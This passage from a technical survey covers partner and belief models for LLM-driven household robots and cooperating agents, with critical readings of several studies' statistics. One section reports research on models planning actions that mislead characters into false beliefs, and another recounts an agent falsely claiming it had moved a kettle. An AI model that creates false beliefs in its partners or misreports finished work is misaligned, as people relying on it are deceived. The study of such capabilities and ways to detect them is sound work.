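After three rounds the success rates were 67% and 54%, a difference of three trials. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.56, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 13 successes in one group, the other would have needed 21 to bring p below 0.05. Confirming a true difference of 67% against 54% would take roughly 240 trials per group. The gap is in the same direction in every round, but the rounds probably follow the same trials, so they aren't separate evidence. Removing perspective-taking also removed a model call, so any real benefit might come from the extra reasoning rather than from considering the partner.

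The evidence that a structured partner model works better than the unstructured two-step prompt is weaker. The structured model had one more success on each of two tasks, mining iron and crafting a pickaxe, which is the smallest difference the experiment could have produced. On iron, the difference appeared only after the third round of conversation.

Samples of this size can detect large effects, such as a rise from 7 successes to 16, for which p is about 0.02. They are too small to establish gains of one to three trials, or to rule out that perspective-taking helps twice as much as it seemed to here. The axe conversation gives designers a better reason than these success rates to separate the partner's beliefs from fact, because it shows a specific error that the separation would make visible.

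### Inferring beliefs from actions

People often act without explaining themselves, but their actions are also evidence of what they believe. Inverse planning runs planning backwards, from observed actions to the beliefs and desires under which those actions would have made sense. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it as a model of how people understand one another in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), they used a POMDP to infer beliefs and desires together.

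A later experiment shows why beliefs and desires have to be inferred together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who watched this scene judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected the Mexican truck behind the building. They inferred both a desire for food from a truck that never appears and a false belief about where that truck was.

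The researchers' model makes the same judgement with Bayes' rule. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, V is what the person sees in it, B₀ and B₁ are their beliefs before and after looking, D is their desires and A is their action. From right to left, the factors cover how plausible the combination was beforehand, whether the person would have seen this, whether they would have drawn this conclusion and whether they would then have acted this way. The model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the best action available to them, so one odd step does not rule out a hypothesis. It also assumes that walking takes effort, which makes the student's detour informative because he would not have made it without a reason.

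#### A worked example

The robot has moved a mug to the bedroom, and its partner comes home wanting the mug. The partner passes the half-open bedroom door on the way in and may have noticed it there. The robot therefore assigns a 50% chance that the partner believes the mug is in the kitchen and a 50% chance that the partner believes it is in the bedroom.

The partner walks to the kitchen. Somebody who expected the mug there would do so perhaps 90% of the time. Somebody who expected it in the bedroom might still do so 20% of the time, for instance to fill the kettle first. The probability that the partner holds the false belief becomes:

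(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the partner then searches along the counter, which is 70% likely under the first hypothesis and 10% likely under the second, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 97%.

This assumes that the partner wants the mug. Suppose there is an even chance that they want to wash their hands instead, which would take them to the kitchen 95% of the time whatever they believe about the mug. The walk to the kitchen then raises the probability of the false belief only from 50% to 62%, so it is much weaker evidence when the partner's desire is unknown.

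Baker and colleagues also tested a simplified model in which people always know the true state of the world. It could not reproduce what observers infer about beliefs and desires together. In the mug example, a robot using this model would assume that its partner knows the mug is in the bedroom. When the partner walked to the kitchen, the robot would conclude that the partner probably doesn't want the mug, lowering the probability that they do from 50% to 17%. It might then put the mug away while its partner was looking for it.

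Other people's actions can also reveal facts about the world. If the student had gone round the building and stayed there, an observer who couldn't see the far spot could have inferred that it held a truck he preferred to the Korean one. Similarly, if a robot in the corridor sees its partner go into the bedroom to get the mug and not search elsewhere afterwards, it can infer that the mug was probably there.

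#### Using a language model to predict the partner

The 90% and 20% figures in the example were invented. A robot has to get them from a model of how people behave. Calculating the best plan under every hypothesis is slow, so several recent systems use a language model to estimate these figures instead. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) takes the likelihood of each action from a language model, accumulates these likelihoods over the episode and selects the hypothesis with the highest total. For a partner model, it would be better to keep the probabilities as well, since a hypothesis that wins with 62% is less certain than one that wins with 97%.

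*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) puts such a system on a robot arm. A person and the robot build a structure from nine coloured pieces, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For every picture the person might have, one model call predicts what the person would do, and another compares the predictions with what they did. The comparison gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. The same calculation uses both the person's messages and their actions as evidence.

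In a pilot with five graduate students, the full system needed fewer steps and earned higher trust ratings than either a version without the inference or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Five participants are too few to tell how well these results would hold for other people. The task also leaves out false beliefs, because both parties can see every piece and every move, and only the goal is hidden.

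Their description also suggests that, without a correction, the program counts early evidence again at every step. The comparison covers the person's whole history of actions, but Bayes' rule multiplies its result by a belief that already reflects the earlier actions. In the mug example, counting the same walk to the kitchen twice would raise the robot's estimate from 82% to 95%, even though the robot had learned nothing new.

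Inverse planning can also only choose among the hypotheses it has. A robot whose list contains only "tea" and "washing-up" cannot infer that its partner wants the mug to hold paint water. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a cooking assistant that infers goals from actions and spoken preferences together, without a fixed list. If somebody asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, BALI infers that pasta is more likely than rice.

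### Dynamic belief graphs

The examples so far concern one belief at a time, but people hold several that affect one another. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) models six linked beliefs of people threatened by wildfires: that the fire would damage their home or neighbourhood, that they might be injured or die, and that other people or animals might be injured or die. It uses surveys from disasters including the 2019 Kincade fire in California and the 2021 Marshall fire in Colorado.

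The graph differs from the belief graphs described earlier, whose items were objects such as mugs. Here each item is a belief that may be true or false of the person, and each link says how far two beliefs strengthen or weaken each other. Six yes-or-no beliefs allow 64 combinations, and the model gives each one a probability:

P(b) ∝ exp(Σ φ_i(b_i) + Σ φ_ij(b_i, b_j))

The first sum measures how well each belief fits the new observation and the person's previous beliefs. The second measures how well the beliefs fit together. For both sums, a small trained component computes scores from a larger language model's internal representation of the relevant text.

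Nobody told the model what the residents believed. During training it sees what a resident observed, such as an evacuation order or nearby flames, and what they did next. It proposes beliefs q that would explain the action, and training maximises:

E_q[log P(action | beliefs)] − KL(q ‖ beliefs predicted from the past and the observation)

The first term rewards beliefs that make the action likely. The second penalises beliefs that differ from those expected given the person's earlier beliefs and new observation. Training is therefore a form of inverse planning. In the test, the model updates beliefs from observations alone and predicts the action. The table gives its accuracy with the language model Qwen3-8B, first on a choice between four immediate reactions and then on whether the person finally evacuated.

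| Method | Immediate reaction | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic belief graph | 84% | 92% |
| Same graph, trained only to predict actions | 48% | 78% |
| As above, without links between beliefs | 48% | 78% |
| AutoToM | 39% | 70% |
| Language model asked directly | 28% | 69% |

AutoToM has a language model propose hypotheses about a person's mind and estimate their probabilities. Its 70% on the final decision barely beats the 68.88% that five of the six language models scored when asked directly. Those five models' F1 scores, which measure balance between the two answers, are what a program would get by giving everybody the same answer. AutoToM had no training on the surveys, however, so comparing it with Chen and colleagues' model doesn't isolate the value of the graph. Tests with parts of their model removed are more informative. Most of the gain came from the training objective,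 and without that objective the links made no difference to accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that the links help the model reproduce which beliefs rise and fall together, but this is a different result from improving accuracy.

#### Are they the residents' beliefs?

The surveys had also asked people to rate each belief from 1 to 5, and the researchers held these ratings back to check the model's inferences. The rank correlation between inferred and reported beliefs ranged from 0.18, for "I might die", to 0.41, for damage to the neighbourhood. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the rankings. People gave the ratings after the fire and may have misremembered their beliefs, which could explain some of the mismatch. Most also rated their own risk of injury or death as low, which left little variation to predict. Still, the model predicts 92% of final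 decisions but agrees only loosely with people's own reports, so it is better at predicting their actions than inferring their beliefs.

Without belief labels, the model can learn a belief backwards, so that a high value for "my home is in danger" means that the person feels safe. Chen and colleagues prevent this by tying each belief to the language model's reading of its wording. In another test, they removed this tie, and all six correlations turned negative, between −0.23 and −0.34. Accuracy on immediate reactions still rose slightly, to 87%, while accuracy on final decisions fell to 86%. A designer who checked only the predictions could therefore have missed that the partner model had every belief reversed.

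The model's predictions depend on the beliefs it infers. Reversing beliefs the model was confident about changed 65% of predicted immediate reactions, while reversing those near fifty-fifty changed 16%. Part of this difference is expected, because reversing a confident belief changes its value more. The test does not show that the residents acted on their own beliefs.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Prompts that began "You are a resident" reproduced the relations among people's beliefs better than prompts about a resident in the third person (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.41), and predicted final decisions better (92% against 84%). The researchers suggest that a model speaking as the person reproduces the common tendency to underestimate one's own danger. That would favour perspective-taking prompts that have the model speak as its partner, but the evidence is mixed, because first-person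 prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning reproduced the relations no better than the third-person ones.

The most useful result for a household robot may be that a short list of well-chosen beliefs can be enough. Four of the six beliefs gave 83% accuracy on immediate reactions, almost as much as all six, while two gave 62%. The training is harder to transfer, because a robot would need many records of what people saw and did in its kind of situation, and one partner at home won't supply enough of them.

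### How many levels to keep

The entries in the partner model so far are first-order beliefs. A second-order entry would be "my partner thinks I believe the mug is in the kitchen", and further levels could be added indefinitely. Cuzzolin cites an argument that mutual understanding between people and machines requires at least second-order models. Some situations do require them. To interpret the Hanabi hint, for example, the player had to consider what Alice thought the player knew.

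Over whole games of Hanabi, more levels did not mean more points. Sun and colleagues gave Gemini Flash graphs of different depths, with ten games for each combination:

| Graph in the prompt | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Own beliefs only | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Plus first-order beliefs | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Plus second-order beliefs | not tested | 1.7 |
| Deliberately false graph | not reported | 1.9 |

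In three-player games, scores were 1.0 point higher when agents recorded their own beliefs (p = 0.061), but adding first-order beliefs halved the gain. In five-player games, scores were 1.5 points lower with first-order beliefs (p = 0.043) and 1.6 points lower with second-order beliefs (p = 0.029). The paper's abstract instead gives p = 0.029 for the 1.5-point difference. Neither five-player result would be significant after the usual correction for four comparisons with the same baseline, and all scores were very low for a game with a maximum of 25.

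Sun and colleagues conclude that depth should suit the number of players. But the deliberately false graph lowered performance by 1.4 points, about as much as the accurate graphs with partner beliefs did, so the harm may come from filling the prompt with material the model handles badly, whatever its depth. Nesting adds material. An agent with four partners has four sets of first-order beliefs to maintain, four more about what each partner thinks the agent believes, and another twelve if it tracks what the partners believe about one another.

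Coordination can also fail because an agent's depth of reasoning doesn't suit its partner's. When two people meet in a corridor and both step aside the same way, each has reacted to the other without expecting the other to react too. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, reproduced this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B and score only if they choose differently. They start with the same choice and see each other's last move. A zero-order agent switches, to differ from what its partner just did. A first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays put. A second-order agent expects its partner to stay put, so it switches.

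| Pair of agents | Points, out of 75 | Steps to finish in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and zero | 0 | 100 (never finished) |
| First and first | 0 | 96 |
| Second and second | 0 | 84 |
| Zero and second | 0 | 95–99 |
| Zero and first | 75 | 44 |
| First and second | 75 | 49–51 |

Two first-order agents both stay put indefinitely, while pairs one level apart coordinate immediately. The figures average 30 runs, but all used the same random seed and a setting that makes the model's choices nearly fixed, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent runs. The pattern was less clear in a game with three options and more random choices, where one mismatched pair averaged 66 points and one matched pair averaged only 47.

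Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts the partner's next move three times, as if the partner were zero-, first- and second-order, and counts how often each prediction fails. One version always uses the prediction with the fewest failures. It scored 70 to 75 points with every fixed partner, but two copies of it scored 0 together because they adapted in the same way at the same time. Another version, which chose among the predictions at random but favoured the more accurate ones, scored 68 with a copy of itself.

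None of these agents could talk to each other while they worked. A robot that can say "after you" has less need to work out how deeply its partner is reasoning. In a house with one partner, the designer can keep first-order entries for facts the partner might act on, chiefly those that have changed without the partner noticing. Second-order entries are worth adding one at a time, where an error would change what somebody does. If the partner calls out that the mug is in the bedroom while the robot's motors drown out its microphone, the partner will think the robot knows and won't repeat it. The robot can record that belief only if it has some sign that it missed a message, such as seeing its partner speak. When it hears and acknowledges a message, it can briefly record that its partner knows it heard.

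## Using the partner model to decide what to say

The robot has moved the mug to the bedroom, and its partner is now walking towards the kitchen. From this, the robot infers an 82% chance that its partner expects the mug to be in the kitchen. It could call out where the mug is or let the partner search. To decide, the robot can use the partner model to compare its own beliefs with those it attributes to its partner and look for a difference that would change what the partner does. If it finds one, its message needs to contain little beyond that difference.

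Suppose a pointless search would take the partner 120 seconds and listening to the robot would take 10. Speaking then saves an average of 0.82 × 120 − 10 = 88 seconds. If the chance of a false belief were only 5%, speaking would take an average of 4 seconds more than it saved, so the robot should keep quiet. It should also keep quiet when the partner is only going to wash their hands, even if they are wrong about the mug.

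### Treating a message as an action

A system called PCE makes this comparison for every available action, including messages. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, observed that language models make assumptions while reasoning about what to do, such as "the partner may know where the cupcake is", but rarely weigh them against each other. PCE arranges these assumptions in a tree, with one branch for each assumption being true and one for its being false. Each path ends in an action, which receives the score:

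U = L × G − λC

L is the likelihood that the assumptions on that path are true, G is how much the action would help if they are, and C is a penalty for moving or for sending a message, based on the message's length. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A language model estimates L and G on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

Scoring each path separately can undervalue questions. Suppose the robot has lost track of the mug and gives it a 40% chance of being in the bedroom and 30% each of being in the kitchen and the hall. Counting only gains, searching the bedroom scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the tree attaches "ask the partner" to the other two paths, with a gain of 0.8, asking scores only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on each. But asking would help wherever the mug is, so its expected gain is 0.8.

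PCE still did well in two simulated household tests. In C-WAH, two agents do chores such as setting a table, and in TDW-MAT they carry scattered objects to a goal location. With GPT-4o mini, PCE finished C-WAH tasks in an average of 42.8 steps, compared with 46.8 for the next best system, and sent 1.7 messages per task, while the other systems sent 6 to 10. In TDW-MAT it delivered 87.5% of the objects, while CoELA, an older system that drafts a message at every planning step, delivered 62.5%. In that test, PCE sent about a quarter as many messages as CoELA but used 75% more tokens in total because it reasons more before acting.

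The stronger reason for sending fewer messages is their effect on the person who has to read them. Seo and colleagues had 12 people work with three versions of the agent: one that chose when to speak, one that never spoke and one that spoke before every physical action. Participants rated the selective version highest for appropriateness, usefulness, efficiency and trust. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work and that silence left the agent's intentions unclear.

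### CoBel-World's cycle

PCE mentions a partner's knowledge only when it comes up in the model's reasoning. CoBel-World, whose symbolic belief language appeared earlier, checks it routinely. Each agent runs through these stages, most of them as separate calls to a language model:

1. **Update.** The agent revises its own beliefs from what it sees and what its partner writes. It then rereads the conversation from the partner's side and records what the partner could have learned from it.
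2. **Prediction.** The agent writes the best plan for itself. It then takes the partner's part, in a prompt that opens with "I am" and the partner's name, and writes three plans the partner might follow.
3. **Conflict check.** The agent compares the plans and the two sets of beliefs. It looks for clashing plans, such as both agents exploring the same living room, and for important facts that only one of them has. The prompt tells it to tolerate small differences and answer "yes" only to serious ones.
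4. **Message or action.** If the answer is "yes", the agent lists the relevant facts that only it knows and sends those together with its plan. Otherwise it gets on with its work.

In the mug example, the robot would predict that its partner will search the kitchen, notice that only it knows the mug is in the bedroom, and send: "The mug is in the bedroom. I'm taking the tray to the dining table."

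The prompts leave two gaps. The message may contain only what the sender knows and plans, so a robot that has lost the mug has no prescribed way to ask its partner about it. The robot also updates its estimate of the partner's beliefs using only the conversation. If the partner watched from the bedroom doorway as the robot put the mug down, this step would not record that the partner knows where it is, and the robot might interrupt them to say so. A designer could fix both gaps by adding a question to the message format and updating the estimate from what the partner could see.

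*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) suggests a similar limit on how short a message can be for teams of language models without bodies. Its agents shared only their action, the state they had evidence for and any result others could reuse, and kept their deliberation private. They did about as well as agents that wrote freely, with far fewer tokens.

### How much the cycle helped

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared CoBel-World with CoELA and with CaPo, in which certain events trigger a multi-round discussion. They ran C-WAH in two forms. In the symbolic form, agents receive a list of everything in their current room, and in the visual form they work from camera images that other software converts into text. The table shows the better of the two rival systems for each result. Its last column compares the number of tokens CoBel-World used for messages with the number used by CoELA, which always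 used fewer than CaPo.

| Test and model | CoBel-World | Better rival | Fewer message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT, Qwen3-32B | 84.6% delivered | 77.2% | 60% |
| TDW-MAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79% |
| TDW-MAT, GPT-4o | 85.1% | 80.7% | 64% |
| C-WAH symbolic, Qwen3-32B | 65.1 steps | 71.3 | 77% |
| C-WAH symbolic, DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.7 steps | 59.1 | 73% |
| C-WAH symbolic, GPT-4o | 52.3 steps | 59.9 | 68% |
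| C-WAH visual, Qwen3-32B | 99.3 steps | 120.3 | 79% |
| C-WAH visual, DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.4 steps | 107.1 | 84% |
| C-WAH visual, GPT-4o | 71.3 steps | 98.7 | 69% |

CoBel-World reports using 64 to 79% fewer communication tokens and improving task efficiency by 4 to 28%, though its table shows token reductions of 60 to 84%. The 28% comes from GPT-4o in the visual C-WAH test, and the 4% is a gain in percentage points on TDW-MAT. Conventional planning programs without a language model sometimes did better than CoELA or CaPo. A pair of them needed 101.6 steps in the visual C-WAH test, and CoBel-World with Qwen3-32B beat that by only about 2%.

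As with PCE, the reductions cover only messages. CoBel-World also uses tokens for updates, predictions and conflict checks, but Wang, Wu and colleagues leave these out of their measure of communication and don't report total token use.

Removing belief updating and prediction raised the number of steps from 52 to 68, which is the best evidence that the cycle helps. We can't tell from this result how much of the benefit comes from better messages, because an agent that predicts its partner's plan can also go to a different room without saying anything.

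An agent can benefit from a CoBel-World partner without running the system itself. On TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, one CoELA and one CoBel-World agent delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. Replacing one CoELA agent gave more than half of the gain from replacing both. Some of that gain may come from the CoBel-World agent's own better planning, since it also does half the carrying. Adding agents also helped. Three CoBel-World agents finished C-WAH tasks in 47 steps, and four finished in 43.

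Some messages were plainly wrong. In one, Bob told Alice that he planned to put a loaf of bread into an orange. In another episode, Alice's partner model correctly placed Bob in the office, but she ignored it and went there anyway.

### When agents talk about things neither has seen

Messages between agents can reduce duplicated actions while lowering task success. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, added free-form messages to PARTNR, the household test for two partners. Each agent kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had found, but no model of its partner. Without messages, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action on the same target at 94% of the moments when both were planning. Messages cut this to under 2%, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 71% to 53%. The two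 other models tested showed the same pattern, with success falling by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

Sending a message used up a turn in that version, which might explain the lost tasks. So Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also let agents attach messages to their actions without using an extra turn. The Sonnet agents then sent over three times as many messages, often near-identical status reports, and completed only 41% of tasks.

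They also checked what the messages referred to. When sending a message used up a turn, 66% of the things mentioned were things neither agent had yet seen, and only 12% were things the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Some of the unseen items came from the task instruction, so the sender had not always invented them. Still, a plan to "take the lamp from the living room" gives the receiver no new information if nobody has found the lamp. Comparing the two agents' records before speaking, as CoBel-World does, would have revealed this.

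### Storing what a partner says

One PARTNR episode shows how a false message can spoil a task. Two agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then to a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot falsely announced that it had moved the kettle. The other agent, a simulated human, had just reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but it replied that this phase was complete. When the robot then admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, its partner said the kettle had already been moved. The agents later gave up on the lamp and the backpack and tried to carry the kettle, which neither had found, to the dining room. They completed none of the task, while agents that didn't communicate had completed 83% of it.

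The second agent should have stored the first message as something like this:

- own belief: kettle not found in the kitchen; source: own search, step 1;
- partner's belief: kettle moved to the entryway; source: partner's message, step 1; status: unchecked.

The entryway was the obvious place to check. If the robot had stored sources, it would also have detected that its partner was only repeating the robot's own claim.

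CoBel-World's belief language keeps a partner's reports separate in this way, but the prompts by Wang, Wu and colleagues partly undo the separation. The prompt for updating Alice's own beliefs also instructs the model to infer what she can learn from her conversation with Bob and record it as her belief. Alice's record therefore lists Bob's claims both as his beliefs and as hers, without any check before she adopts them.

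An agent that verified everything would get little benefit from having a partner, so the amount of checking should depend on the claim. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the mug is in the bedroom and a 60% chance that it is in the kitchen, and its partner says it is in the bedroom. If the partner would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when the mug is in the kitchen, the probability rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.03), or about 92%. That is enough to justify driving to the bedroom, where the robot can check the claim without a separate trip. A claim that a job is finished needs more checking, because accepting it removes the robot's reason to go and look. A partner's statement about their own plans usually needs no check at the time, since nobody else knows those plans better, though they can change.

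### Advice from an expert

MindForge agents talk to transfer knowledge as well as to coordinate. In the standard setup, an agent in Minecraft gets four attempts at a task and starts a conversation with its partner only after failing. Each conversation round has six messages. The table shows success rates with different partners, using the per-model results of Lică and colleagues.

| Task and model | Alone | Human expert | GPT-4 expert | Equal partner |
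|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 83.3% | 53.7% | 33.3% |
| Dirt, Mixtral-8x7B | 29.2% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 29.2% |
| Dirt, Llama 3.1-8B | 12.5% | 58.3% | 16.6% | 4.0% |
| Wood, Mistral-7B | 33.3% | not tested | 45.8% | 20.8% |
| Wood, Mixtral-8x7B | 50.0% | not tested | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Wood, Llama 3.1-8B | 7.0% | not tested | 12.5% | 7.0% |

The average gain on dirt is about 50 points with the human expert and about 19 with GPT-4. The paper's text reports these averages as 57.85 and 16.1, but the first is the result for Mixtral alone and the second is the result for Mistral alone.

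Expert advice helped every model, some much more than others. With GPT-4 as the expert, Mixtral successfully collected dirt in nine more trials out of 24, while Llama did so in just one more. The human expert did much better than GPT-4, but was one of the paper's authors and so knew the system well. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a poorer grasp of what its partner misunderstood or just gave poorer advice.

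The agents seem to have retained some of the advice. After the conversations ended, Mixtral agents working alone with their stored beliefs collected dirt in 41.7% of trials, up from 29.2%. Agents that had discussed dirt also did better at collecting wood, by about 8 to 10 percentage points for each model. Each of these gains amounts to only two or three trials.

Lică and colleagues also let the weaker agent ask for help whenever it was unsure, not just after a failure. Success rates hardly changed. Mistral-7B never asked, because it always acted confidently. An agent can be completely confident in a false belief, so an expert watching it should also be able to start the conversation.

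### Conversations between equals

Two weak agents without an expert did no better than one. Across the six comparisons in the table, the success rate fell in four and did not change in two. Lică and colleagues attribute this to agents reinforcing each other's mistakes. If both believe that digging dirt takes a tool, neither has a reason to correct the other. This explanation is plausible, but no single drop exceeds three trials in 24, so the results are stronger evidence that talking didn't help than that it did harm.

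Equal partners, in this case pairs of Mixtral agents, did improve by talking to each other after GPT-4 had advised them. Their success rate on dirt rose from 62% to 79% over seven turns of conversation. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 had helped for a single round, but the description of the experiment doesn't give the number of rounds. If there were 24 pairs, as in the other tests, four more succeeded after the conversation than before it.

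Extra attempts could account for much of this. Agents alternate between talking and trying the task, and a normal trial with four attempts allows only three rounds of talk. If each of the seven turns brought another attempt, and the remaining pairs had an 8% chance of success on each one, the total would rise from 62% to 79% even if the conversation didn't help. A fair test would give other pairs the same number of attempts without letting them talk.

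#### The jury theorem

Lică and colleagues compare the result to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), which applies to a group choosing between two answers by majority vote. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to be right. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of three is right 65% of the time and a group of eleven 75%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a group of three does worse than a single voter and is right 35% of the time.

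The theorem fits MindForge poorly. The experiment added rounds of conversation rather than voters, and two agents can't form a majority when they disagree. Their judgements aren't independent either. Both agents run on the same model, so they probably share many false beliefs, and they share more after talking to each other. In the extreme case where two agents always make the same mistakes, asking the second doesn't improve accuracy.

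The theorem also requires voters to be right more than half the time, which these agents may not be. Pairs of agents using the larger Llama 3.1-70B, with no expert, raised their success rate at crafting a pickaxe from 20% to 33% over three rounds. If success at the task is a rough measure of how often an agent is right, the theorem predicts that pooling such agents' votes would make them worse. A simpler explanation for any real benefit is that each agent sometimes knows something the other doesn't and shares it when they talk. If so, designers should pair agents that have different information or use different models, and more rounds between copies of one model would matter less.

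All the models in MindForge date from 2023 or 2024, and current models are unlikely to make mistakes such as treating a tool as necessary for digging dirt. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do now. Shared errors are more likely to remain a problem, because two copies of a newer model will still have learned from the same data.

### Using the partner model to mislead

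An agent that knows what its partner has missed can tell them or keep them from finding out. For example, the robot could leave the mug in the kitchen while its partner watches, then move it after they go out. The partner would still believe the mug was in the kitchen, even though everything they saw was real and the robot never said anything false.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plan actions that lead characters to hold particular beliefs. They gave each model a list of goals such as "Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room" and "the laptop is in the reception". The model could send characters into and out of rooms, move objects and change their settings, but it could not tell the characters anything. To achieve both goals, it could bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia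 to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to the reception. Harder goals concerned what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three such requirements.

Of the test's 600 tasks, 440 involved at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Forty human participants, who split the tasks and used a drag-and-drop display, succeeded on 55%. Two older Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so its score probably understates what the best current models can do.

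Models and people both found true beliefs easier to create than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but the difference need not reflect reluctance to deceive. To create a true belief, the model only has to let a character see something, whereas a false belief usually also requires hiding a later change from that character. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models.

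GPT-5's answers to questions about a story were a poor guide to which tasks it could complete. Each task also had a version in which the model only had to answer questions about who believed what. GPT-5 solved 74 of the false-belief tasks by acting but failed the matching questions, and in 62 cases it answered the questions correctly but failed the task.

The characters in these tasks always went where the model sent them and never acted on their own. A real partner might come back early and see the robot holding the mug. The tasks also assigned goals without motives, so the experiment measures whether models can produce false beliefs, not whether they would choose to.

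Keeping beliefs in writing makes some deception easier to catch. A program can compare each outgoing message with the sender's recorded beliefs and flag any contradiction, such as a robot telling its partner the mug is in the kitchen when it believes the mug is in the bedroom. This works only if the robot acts on the beliefs it records, and it would miss the methods in the study by Slater and colleagues, which involve no messages. To cover those, the program should also check whether an action has left the partner with a false belief about something they are likely to need, and have the robot correct it. For example, a robot that moves the mug while its partner is out should tell them before they go looking for it.

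## Testing whether partner information improves teamwork

Suppose a robot with a partner model sets the table faster than a robot without one. Knowing what its partner believes may have helped, but there are other possible causes:

- The robot may know more about the world. If its record now includes what its partner has seen, it knows the mug is in the bedroom and does not have to search.
- The robot may see what its partner is doing. If the partner is carrying the mug, the robot can fetch the tray instead, without considering what the partner believes.
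- The robot has a longer prompt, and often an extra model call. More reasoning may help whatever it is about, and more text may distract the model.

The ablations of MindForge and CoBel-World removed whole components at a time, so they cannot tell these causes apart.

### Three kinds of partner information in PARTNR

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated some of them on PARTNR's household tasks. A robot and a simulated human ran on the same language model and sent each other no messages. Both knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects. PARTNR normally gives the robot the human's view as well as its own, so the researchers first limited each agent to its own field of view. They then switched three kinds of information on and off:

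- **Partner's state.** When the agents are in the same room, each receives a description of what the other is visibly doing, such as walking or picking up an apple. Otherwise it learns only that its partner is in another room.
- **Object knowledge.** When the agents are in the same room, they pool everything they know about the positions and states of objects. The pooled entries do not show who supplied them.
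- **Prediction.** Each time an agent plans, it writes down its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The researchers ran all eight combinations with four models on the same 1,000 tasks, for a total of 32,000 episodes. The table shows the results without prediction. "Steps" are simulator steps, and "wasted effort" is the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to all actions.

| Model | Measure | Neither | Object knowledge | Partner's state | Both |
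|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Success | 60.9% | 54.3% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| | Steps | 4,214 | 4,914 | 4,022 | 3,781 |
| | Wasted effort | 62.3% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Success | 76.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| | Steps | 3,056 | 3,041 | 3,425 | 3,095 |
| | Wasted effort | 39.4% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Success | 80.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
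| | Steps | 4,118 | 3,081 | 3,193 | 2,911 |
| | Wasted effort | 44.3% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Success | 82.3% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| | Steps | 3,857 | 2,951 | 3,112 | 2,794 |
| | Wasted effort | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.1% | 27.5% |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model; for DeepSeek, it fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Pooling object knowledge shortened episodes by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek but barely changed their success rates. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that seeing the partner's state mainly improves the quality of the work, while pooling knowledge mainly improves its speed.

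The table supports this only in part. Seeing the partner's state also shortened episodes by 22% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek, nearly as much as pooling did. For Llama 70B, pooling did not change episode length, and seeing the partner's state increased it by 12%. No combination raised any model's success rate by more than 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of a difference between two runs (about two points). The evidence is strongest for the reduction in wasted effort.

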